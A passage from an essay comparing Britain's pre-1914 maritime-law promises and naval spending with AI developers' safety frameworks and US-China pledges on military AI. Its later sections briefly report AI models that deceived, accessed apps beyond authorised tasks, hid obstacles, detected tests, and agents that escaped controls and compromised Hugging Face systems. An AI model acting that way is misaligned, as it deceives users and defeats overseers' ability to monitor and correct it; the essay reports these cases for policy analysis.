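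The United States had the most bargaining power but made limited use of it. In November 1914 its Secretary of State told Norway that he did not see how he could join other governments in a protest, according to Freure's *When Memory and Reality Clash* (2012), which describes the American objections of those months as mild. The US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1916* include a defence of the government's record that calls its protest of late December 1914 vigorous, but the protest did not change British policy.

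If Lambert is right, fear of American opinion helped persuade the cabinet to give up its most drastic plans in the first weeks of the war. Ministers may then have become bolder as they learned how much Washington would tolerate.

The end of the trade also fits this explanation. German planners had thought the United States was the only neutral strong enough to keep the route open. It entered the war against Germany in April 1917 and, after long negotiations with Britain, imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands that July. The embargo helped close the route, and in 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing.

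### The submarine campaign and the memoirs

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, where its submarines might sink merchant ships without warning. It justified this by citing Britain's violations of maritime law and the failure of neutrals to resist them. In a note of 16 February it told Washington that it might reconsider if the Americans could get Britain to observe the Declaration of London.

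The Americans then proposed that Germany stop attacking merchant ships without warning and that Britain, in return, let food through to German civilians under American supervision. Germany accepted in part but also asked for raw materials. Britain refused and then issued its order of 11 March.

Historians disagree about how much weight to give the German justification. Freure writes that Britain aimed from the start to starve the German population, and that American policy left Germany with little choice. He draws on John Coogan's *The End of Neutrality* (1981), which argues that Germany would almost certainly not have begun unrestricted submarine warfare if Washington had enforced its rights evenly against both sides. Kramer disputes that Britain aimed at starvation from the start. He writes that in the autumn of 1914 the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians,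 and that it banned all German trade only after the submarine declaration.

Coogan's argument gives too little weight to what the German navy expected to gain. *Trade in War* reports that the German government was at first optimistic that submarines would drive Britain out of the war within six weeks. That prospect would have been tempting even if Britain had kept to the code. The British violations made the campaign easier to defend in Germany and to neutrals, but Americans still would not accept the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, which killed 1,198 people, and Germany suspended the campaign in September.

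In *My Memoirs, Volume II* (1919), Tirpitz recalls Chancellor Bethmann telling him on 19 August 1914 that the British were diverting Dutch grain ships into their own ports. Tirpitz wanted to expose this publicly as a breach of neutrality, but could not persuade Bethmann. By his account, Bethmann hoped for a quick reconciliation and had called the war with England "only a thunderstorm". If this is true, Bethmann held back because he wanted an early peace, and his silence is not evidence that he had ever trusted British law.

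In a passage reprinted as *Alfred von Tirpitz on German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain*, Tirpitz says that Bethmann and Hugo von Pohl, the chief of the naval staff, agreed on the war zone without consulting him and against his advice. He thought the declaration premature, but once Germany had made it, he thought Germany should not have softened it unless Britain changed some of its interpretations of maritime law.

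These memoirs are a poor guide to what Germans believed before the war. Tirpitz wrote them after the defeat, when he had good reason to show that he had seen the danger and others had ignored him. They also give a misleading impression of his caution about submarines. In November 1914 he told an American journalist, Karl von Wiegand, that the United States had not protested when Britain closed the North Sea, and asked what it would say if Germany declared a submarine war on all enemy merchant ships. The interview appeared in December, several weeks before Pohl's declaration.

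The minutes of 1912 and Moltke's assessment of 1914 show that German army officers and civil servants had expected the worst of Britain at sea. This contradicts Tirpitz's claim that Germans outside the navy had "quite overlooked" Britain's power and its determination to defeat them.

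## Naval spending after each commitment, and what the cases share

German planners expected Britain to cut off their trade, but their papers record the views of only a few dozen officials. Naval budgets show what governments were willing to pay for. If the British promises of 1856, 1907 or 1909 reassured a rival, it should then have built fewer warships or built them more slowly.

Crisher and Souva, in *Power at Sea*, measured every navy from 1865 to 2011 by the total tonnage of its active warships. Their series starts nine years too late to cover the Declaration of Paris. Tonnage in service also responds slowly to policy changes, because a battleship took two or three years to build. Budgets and counts of new ships reflect a decision sooner. The Admiralty gathered such figures on foreign navies for Parliament, though it warned in 1911 that they might contain "material inaccuracies" because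 of how other countries presented their estimates (Hansard 1911).

The table compares the navies before and after each agreement. Amounts are total naval spending in one year unless the table says otherwise.

| Agreement | Power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Paris, 1856 | France | 11 battleships in use (1852) | 26 battleships in use (1859) |
| Prize court convention, 1907 | Britain | £34.6m (1906) | £33.5m (1908) |
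| | France | £13.0m (1906) | £12.8m (1908) |
| | Russia | £12.5m (1906) | £9.8m (1908) |
| | Germany | £12.0m (1906) | £16.6m (1908) |
| | United States | £16.8m (1903) | £28.8m (1909) |
| Declaration of London, 1909 | Britain | £33.5m (1908) | £52.3m (1914) |
| | France | £12.8m (1908) | £25.4m (1914) |
| | Russia | £9.8m (1908) | £26.1m (1914) |
| | Germany | £16.6m (1908) | £23.3m (1914) |
| | United States | £11.9m on ships, guns and repairs (1909) | £9.2m on the same (1911) |

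The French ship counts come from Shipscribe's *The French Navy, 1816-1859*. The continental figures for 1906 and 1908 come from Hansard's *Naval Expenditure of Great Britain*, and the British figures for those years from Hurd and Castle's *German Sea-Power* (1913). The American totals come from Hansard's *Naval Expenditure of Foreign Countries* and the Auckland Star's *Cost of the Navies* (1909). An Admiralty return in the Manawatu Herald's *Naval Expenditure* (1914) supplies the figures for the final year. France's 1914 figure is doubtful because *Brassey's Naval Annual 1915*, edited by Leyland, gives only £19.8 million.

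Three countries spent less on their navies after the Hague conference than before it. French spending had stayed between £12.1 million and £13.1 million every year since 1899, so its fall of £0.2 million after the conference means little. Russia's spending fell by about a fifth, but it made the cut in its 1907 budget, which began five months before the delegates met. It had lost most of its fleet to Japan and then gone through a revolution. Russia spent £4.6 million on new ships and guns in 1905. According to The Times' *The World's Navies* (1909), it planned to spend £1.8 million on them in 1909. By 1914, five years after signing the Declaration of London, it was spending £11.5 million.

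American naval building fell after 1909 and stayed down. *The Naval Annual 1912* (Brassey, 1912) named the United States as the only important power that had not increased new construction that year. But the fall began well before the Senate consented to the Declaration in April 1912, and Americans had stopped worrying much about the British fleet several years earlier.

### French ironclads after 1856

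In January 1857, nine months after the Declaration of Paris, the French navy drew up a programme for 40 fast steam battleships, with transports for 40,000 men. In March 1858 it ordered its first three seagoing ironclads.

The naval historian Andrew Lambert argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Napoleon III wanted to redraw the map of Europe and did not mean to fight Britain. Lambert says Napoleon hoped that a fleet able to attack British dockyards would frighten Britain into supporting him. In 1860 the French ambassador in London warned that France would destroy those dockyards if Britain did not back French policy in what is now Romania.

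The Declaration probably did not cause this building, since France had planned its wooden steam fleet in 1855. It did not cause the slowdown that followed, either. In December 1861 Napoleon gave up his power to raise extra money without consulting the legislature, and the naval programme ran down. Britain was ahead by then. In 1864 it had eleven ironclads in commission to France's five, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*.

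### The German amendments

The next table uses Hurd and Castle's figures for the capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) that Britain and Germany began to build. It leaves out ships that British colonies paid for.

| Year | Britain | Germany | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 | German amendment of 1906 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | Hague conference; Germany publishes the next amendment |
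| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | London conference |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | British naval scare |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | House of Lords rejects the prize bill |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | German amendment of 1912 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | |

The 1906 amendment added six large cruisers to the planned fleet and allowed for bigger battleships. It kept the building rate at three large ships a year, as 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) explains. The amendment came a year before the Hague conference, so it cannot have been a response to anything the delegates did there.

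The German government published the next amendment in November 1907, a few weeks after the Hague conference closed. According to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, it cut a battleship's working life from 25 years to 20, so that replacements fell due sooner. Germany would lay down four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911 and two a year from 1912 to 1917. Despite the timing, the *Dreadnought* is a better explanation for the amendment than the conference. When Britain launched this new kind of battleship in 1906, it made every older one obsolete, including most of Britain's own. This gave Tirpitz a chance to catch up and a reason to replace his ships early.

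On 18 December 1908, while delegates were working on the Declaration of London, Grey separately told the German ambassador that Britain planned to start six capital ships the next year but might build fewer if Germany slowed down. A week later Bülow, the German Chancellor, drew up a schedule of three ships a year from 1909 to 1914 and two a year from 1915 to 1917. Germany would still have built 24 ships, as many as under the existing law, but three of them would have come later. Tirpitz rejected even this as a "humiliation".

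German building slowed after the Declaration of London, but the law of 1908 had already set the drop from four new capital ships a year to two in 1912. Spending on new ships and guns also fell, from £11.7 million in 1911–12 to £10.3 million in 1914–15. Sondhaus shows from Tirpitz's memoirs that Tirpitz had never meant to let the building rate fall to two. The amendment of 1912 partly prevented this by raising the rate to three ships in 1913 and again in 1916.

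### Why the dates prove little

The German navy laws set the building rate years ahead, so even if the whole Reichstag had come to trust Britain in 1909, it would have had to change the law before Germany could build fewer ships.

Britain's own naval building also gave rivals a reason to build. Britain had long tried to keep a fleet equal to the next two navies combined, the "two-power standard", and the Naval Defence Act of 1889 turned this into a building programme. According to figures in Hansard (1911), Britain spent about £6.5 million on new ships and guns in 1890–91, half of it special money under the defence acts, and £13 million in 1904–05. The Declaration of Paris stayed the same throughout those years, but even a French minister who fully trusted Britain to obey it had to consider the fast-growing British fleet.

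Britain then cut its spending on new ships and guns by a third, to £8.5 million in 1908–09, while Germany's rose from £4.3 million to £7.8 million. Britain made the cuts partly for domestic political reasons. Many Liberals had campaigned in 1906 for fewer armaments and more social spending, and their government reduced the yearly programme from four capital ships to three and then to two. The Conservative press asked whether Britain was giving up the seas to pay for old-age pensions. The cuts were a small concession, because Britain still had nine of the new capital ships built or under construction, while Germany had four.

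In 1909 Britain reversed course and started eight ships. In *Sea Power and Naval Strength* (1914), von Maltzahn blamed the naval race partly on British overreaction. Historians disagree about how far British naval policy was a response to Germany. Rose's *Between Empire and Continent* draws on scholars who give more weight to the government's finances after the Boer War, new technology and the defence of a worldwide empire.

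The *Dreadnought* also made budgets harder to interpret. German spending on new ships and guns more than doubled between 1906–07 and 1911–12, while the number of capital ships laid down each year rose only from three to four. Much of the extra money paid for larger ships, so spending would have risen steeply even if Germany had kept building three ships a year.

Lack of money could slow building too. By Hurd and Castle's figures, loans covered more than a quarter of the German naval budget in 1910–11 but only about a ninth in the estimates for 1913–14. As Germany borrowed less, its naval budget almost stopped growing. The army was also expanding by then and needed money.

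### What rivals might have built without the rules

Rivals might have built even more if Britain had promised nothing. Without the Declaration of Paris, for example, Tirpitz might have won approval for five capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911 and started 20 ships instead of 16. The Declaration would then have prevented four ships, but the figures would still show only an increase from three ships a year to four.

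Germany before Tirpitz is the best case for such a hidden effect. It spent £1.8 million on new ships and guns in 1890–91, but only £1 million to £1.25 million a year from 1894 to 1897. Caprivi's planners had less need for warships because they counted on maritime law and a neutral Britain to protect German imports. But the army had priority for funding, which would have kept the navy small anyway. The planners were also not relying on Britain to restrain itself if it fought Germany.

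The best evidence of a hidden effect would be a draft building programme that a government cut back, with a minute giving the maritime rules as the reason. In the nearest known case, in November 1905, Tirpitz held back a plan for a larger fleet because he feared Britain would attack before the fleet was ready. Parliamentary records would also help if they showed that members had won votes against new ships by citing the rules.

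The kinds of ship a rival built could also help show whether it trusted the rules. A country that did could have saved money first on cruisers to protect its trade, while still building battleships for other purposes. The Reichstag refused six cruisers in 1900, but trust in Britain is unlikely to have been the reason, since the refusal came amid the anger over the *Bundesrath*.

A statistical study could test whether countries that depended heavily on neutral ships slowed their naval building more than others after 1907 or 1909. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), an update of Crisher and Souva's data, adds 20 variables and covers the make-up of fleets, which would make the comparison easier. But only five years passed between the Declaration of London and the war, and neither of the later agreements came into force, so even a careful study might not detect an effect.

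### Why the promises reassured so little

Five things could explain why Britain's promises had little effect. Britain could withdraw the promises in wartime. They served British interests, so they revealed little about its intentions. They limited how Britain used its ships but not how many it had. No rival or court could enforce them. And they did not address what rivals most feared or wanted. The agreements had most of these weaknesses at once, so the most useful cases for telling them apart are those where one was missing or where a rival gave its reasons.

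The best explanation for German distrust is that Britain could go back on its word in a war. Germany's economic planners assumed in 1912 that Britain would break the rules, and Aube in France thought any state would do so under pressure. Marcy objected in 1856 for a different reason, which was that the Declaration would hurt the United States even if Britain kept it. Rivals also did not dismiss every promise that Britain could break. Moltke changed his plan for invading France partly because he expected Britain to respect Dutch neutrality, which it could have violated at any time.

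Self-interest accounts for much of the reaction to the Declaration of Paris. Brongniart and Marcy both saw that it suited Britain. Some British reformers wanted to go further for the same reason. Richard Cobden argued in 1862 for protecting private property at sea and ending commercial blockades. Lord Welby, in his preface to *The Political Writings of Richard Cobden* (1903), says Cobden did so because the changes would be "of special advantage to this country".

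Self-interest explains the 1909 case less convincingly. British critics' protests should have made Britain's signature more persuasive abroad, but there is no sign that Germany built fewer ships because Britain had signed. A self-interested promise can also be reliable while the interest lasts, as with Britain's defence of the food trade in 1885.

Legal limits on how a navy may be used leave a rival facing the same fleet. The former Prime Minister Arthur Balfour applied this reasoning to Germany in a passage that Hurd and Castle reprint. He did not believe its government intended to attack anyone, but he thought its forces "as formidable for purposes of aggression as for purposes of defence". Germans could have said the same of the British navy. Yet when Britain built fewer ships between 1906 and 1908, Germany built more. British reductions reassured the Americans more because they removed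 the threat near America, while the Germans still faced a fleet larger than their own across the North Sea.

Limits on ships can also be harder to check than they seem. By Grey's figures in early 1909, Germany might have as many as 21 modern capital ships by 1912. Those figures were based partly on reports, which Tirpitz allowed to spread, that Germany was starting ships ahead of schedule. Sondhaus found that German yards had collected materials early for two ships but had laid down only one early, the *Oldenburg*, by a month.

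Weak enforcement mattered most to countries that expected to need enforcement. Root wanted an international prize court. The German planners had no court to turn to, so they put what hope they had in American power. Neutrals could sometimes make a belligerent back down, though none was obliged to try.

The *Alabama* payment avoided several of these weaknesses. Outside arbitrators decided the case, and Britain paid at once and could not take the money back. In Fearon's terms, the payment was a sunk cost, unlike the maritime agreements. It still did little to make Americans trust Britain as a belligerent, because Britain had paid for its failures as a neutral and kept its navy as strong as before.

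The explanation that fits all four rivals is that the promises did not address what they cared about. Napoleon III wanted British support for his plans in Europe. Russia wanted influence in Asia and around the Turkish Straits. In the 1850s the Americans were quarrelling with Britain over Central America, and they wanted to keep their privateers unless navies also stopped capturing merchant ships.

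Tirpitz wanted Germany to have political influence, which no rule about contraband could give it. Earl Brassey, the founder of the *Naval Annual*, recalled in the 1915 edition that Tirpitz had explained German policy to him in person more than once. Tirpitz said that if other powers had warships in places like the Yangtse valley and Germany had none, it could not expect fair treatment for its merchants there and would be left in "the role of the suppliant". Tirpitz had every reason to sound harmless to a British visitor, but he had made a similar case to Stosch in 1896.

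This last explanation is easy to fit to the past, because a historian can nearly always find some fear or ambition that a treaty left out. A better test is whether rivals felt safer when an arrangement did deal with their main worry. The Americans felt safer after Britain gave up its share of the canal and withdrew from their waters, and Caprivi's planners did when they could count on neutral shipping in a war with France. Neither reassurance came from a British promise about how Britain would fight.

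## Whether rivals would believe a leading AI developer's restraint

The companies that build the most capable AI models also promise restraint, and they can change those promises more easily than Britain could change a treaty. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. If Anthropic believed that OpenAI would stop at a dangerous point, it could stop there too without falling behind, but if it expected OpenAI to carry on, it would have a reason to hurry.

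Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and tie training or releasing such a model to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with filters and to guard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

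### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but in Fearon's account, commitments that tie one's hands are credible because they are inflexible.

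The new policy still promises delays for "highly capable" models, but these promises depend on competitors. Anthropic defines such models roughly as those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
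| All that have or will soon have one can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Only to "strongly consider" a pause |

The last case is probably the most common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On any ordinary reading of "soon", a competitor a few months behind will soon have a similar model, so the first promise would seldom apply. The second promise requires strong evidence about every such competitor, including any in China.

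Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, both tightening and loosening it. In April it added the sentence about considering a pause in other cases. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, demand outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model no longer crosses that threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made that progress much faster than it would have been without them.

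On 10 November Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated the day before had described Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, but a rival would have to read them closely to work out when Anthropic's promises apply.

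Anthropic weakened its promise to pause by making it conditional on what others do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, agrees that the company dropped the commitment but stresses that it kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised more information, including a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now saw no value in any laboratory's safety commitments.

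The rewrite is also evidence of what one leading developer thought of its rivals' promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their own frameworks, but Anthropic still planned for the possibility that it would pause, others would not, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". German officials planned similarly in 1912 when they assumed that Britain would seize neutral grain. The evidence is weaker in Anthropic's case, because a published policy is partly advocacy and the company had a commercial motive for giving up a burdensome promise. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

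### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google

Under a clause OpenAI adopted in April 2025, it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions would make it awkward for OpenAI to loosen its requirements quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

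*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 text, called the framework not much of a commitment and noted that OpenAI had yet to work out how it would respond to the most dangerous level of capability. In August 2026 the company began another rewrite, after an unreleased model came close to that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. Computing power spent on monitoring cannot go into training, so competitors have more reason to take notice of the monitoring than of a new paragraph in a policy.

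Google DeepMind's position is softer. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly, but Google warns that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. Google could cite that warning to justify relaxing the measures when a competitor moves ahead, though the warning does not itself give Google a right to do so. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and Google published the latest without a press release. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found it better overall but still dependent on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

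### How well companies keep their word

Rivals can also look at how companies have treated earlier promises. From 2023 onwards, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to assess the public evidence that each company had kept its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

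A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would get no credit under this method, even though there are good security reasons for saying little. The scores may therefore underestimate what the companies did. They are a better measure of how much reason the companies had given others to believe them, since a competitor has much the same public evidence as the researchers.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and hardly any company had specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. A company can fully comply with a vague policy, so rivals could not have learned from a good compliance record alone when that company would stop.

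### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI gave its rivals something more concrete to judge when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

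Shelving a major product means giving up revenue, but a careless company might have done the same, because customers do not want to pay for software that deceives them and opens accounts without permission. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI puts safety ahead of sales. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that a company with that priority would have shelved the model, and a 60% chance that a purely commercial one would have. The decision should then raise the rival's estimate only to 50%. To raise it further, OpenAI would have to hold back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

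The loss was also fairly short-lived. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the cancelled model had been due. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, also recorded more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

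Competitors could see that OpenAI had cancelled a launch and could read press reports of the reasons. They could not rerun the tests, because they had never had the model, and they could not easily see what OpenAI did with it afterwards. Shelving a model only limits how it is used. The weights still exist, and the company could go on using them in its own research.

Other developers did not obviously slow down. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its general version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Google followed on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Germany had likewise built more battleships while Britain cut back between 1906 and 1908. A competitor may believe that a pause is real and treat it as a chance to catch up.

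On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company put off training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building to safety and security work. These steps restrain capability more directly than cancelling a launch does.

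OpenAI's decision to hold back may not have prompted Anthropic's, since Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September, more than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Both companies had also had alarming incidents. During a test, OpenAI's agents had escaped their controls and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) described temporary slowdowns and new monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic in early September. Similar incidents could have persuaded each company to slow down without either trusting the other.

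Release dates cannot show which of these explanations is right. A model that comes out in October may have finished training in the summer, so a company that decided to slow down in response to OpenAI could still have released several more models. A shortage of chips might also delay a release. Better evidence would be the dates companies started training runs, their plans for computing power, and internal papers giving a rival's restraint as the reason for a change. Most of this is secret. In June, Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

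It is also unclear whether Anthropic's delay was a costly signal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward restraint, a company that cares only about its share price has a reason to announce some. The rise is hard to interpret, though, because rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend. Anthropic clearly gives up little with a separate pledge. Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days by itself.

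### What state laws add

Three American states have turned part of this into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. A company cannot choose to withdraw from these laws. Only the state's legislature can repeal them, or Congress can override them, which some in Washington have been trying to do.

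The companies keep more control than this suggests, because they write the frameworks that the laws require them to publish. In California, a large developer must comply with its own framework, but it may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If this law had covered the document Anthropic rewrote in February, the company could have made the same change legally by publishing the new version and explaining why.

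The legal duty may not cover the promises that rivals care about. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. A state could then punish a company for breaching the legal document, but the company would remain free to abandon the more ambitious one.

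The states differ most in who does the checking. California relies on its attorney general, on companies reporting serious incidents within 15 days, and on employees, whom the law protects if they report dangers. New York shortens the deadline to 72 hours and has large developers register with the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can look for breaches that neither the company nor its employees have reported.

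The state fines are small. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If skipping a month of promised tests brought a company $100 million in extra sales, and the state had an even chance of catching it, a $1 million fine would reduce the expected gain by only $500,000. For most developers, the investigation and the publicity would do more harm than the fine. The European Union can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

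### Making a promise harder to reverse

Outside inspection has advanced further than the other possible remedies. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. Competitors are more likely to believe an assessor who can publish bad news than a company's own report. But both companies let the assessors in voluntarily, and either could stop doing so. Illinois auditors will have more secure access, but an audit of procedures can fail to establish whether a model is safe. The yearly review that Anthropic already commissions, for example, covers only whether the company followed its main procedures.

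A company could also deposit a large sum with an independent body and forfeit it if auditors found that it had released a model without the promised tests. This would tie its hands in Fearon's sense, and the sum could be much larger than any state fine.

Boards could give up some of their freedom as well. At present Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic already needs the trust's consent in one case, when it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that competitors' models would create the risk anyway. The company could extend that veto to any weakening of the policy. It could also give six months' notice before a weaker rule took effect. The leading companies are often only a few months apart, so the notice would give competitors time to respond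 before they fell behind.

The objection is that nobody knows enough about AI risk to fix the rules for long. Anthropic's changes to its rules in 2024 support this. It had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It had also required thorough tests every three months, and found that this led staff to repeat tests when they should have been improving them. A company that could not correct such mistakes would be more predictable but possibly less safe.

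This is a good argument for letting companies change tests and thresholds as they learn, but a much weaker one for letting them relax a safeguard because a competitor has moved ahead. A competitor's progress does not make their own model any safer. A company could reasonably keep the power to tighten its rules at once and replace outdated tests, but need an outsider's consent to lower protection. Anthropic would reply that a safety-minded company that falls far behind loses its influence over how others build AI. If that is right, only rules that also bind its competitors can solve the problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that at the start of December OpenAI made a similar case for common thresholds.

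The naval comparison is too pessimistic here. Britain had no court above it, whereas governments can search AI companies' offices, fine them and stop them from selling a product. Since its shares began trading in November, Anthropic has also had to answer to investors, who can sue if it misleads them about its risks, so its statement to the securities regulator deserves more trust than an ordinary blog post. But a court can enforce only what the law or a contract requires, and American courts have little power over a competitor in China.

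Companies also have to act on their promises far more often than Britain did, since its maritime rules applied only in wartime. Every few months, a leading AI developer has to decide whether to follow its framework, with a valuable model ready and competitors close behind. Rivals can therefore learn from its conduct before the most dangerous decision, provided that following the framework required a large enough sacrifice for the earlier decisions to be informative, and that someone outside the company can check them.

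## Whether rivals would believe a leading AI state's restraint

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise to the other, although American courts can punish a company that breaks the law. Each government would judge its own conduct, as Britain did at sea. So far they have made promises about how they will use AI, but they have not agreed on any limit to how much they build.

### A human in every military decision

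In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he made the narrower promise that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

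The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It did not mention a military agreement. Xi may have accepted Bessent's version in private, but China could later deny it.

This kind of promise closely resembles Britain's, because a commander could break it with one order, using the same weapons as before. It is also harder to check than a rule about cargoes. In 1914 the Dutch could at least see a British cruiser take a ship, but when a missile battery fires with a human involved, the other side cannot tell whether that officer weighed the decision for ten minutes or approved a computer's recommendation in three seconds.

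Both governments probably mean the promise, since neither wants software to start a war by mistake. It should be fairly reliable while that interest lasts, much like Britain's defence of the food trade in 1885. But it can reassure a rival only about accidents, because a government planning a deliberate attack could sign it and still have a general give the order.

### Limits on capability

A promise about capability would cap something a state needs to build powerful AI, such as its stock of specialised chips, the size of its training runs or the pace at which its models improve. If a rival's worst fear is that the leader will become too strong to resist, only this kind of promise addresses that fear.

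Among limits on capability, a limit on chips is harder to break than a limit on training runs. It works like a limit on battleships, because a state that broke it would have to make or buy the chips and build somewhere to run them. A state that already had enough chips could break a limit on training runs by starting a larger one, though the run might take months.

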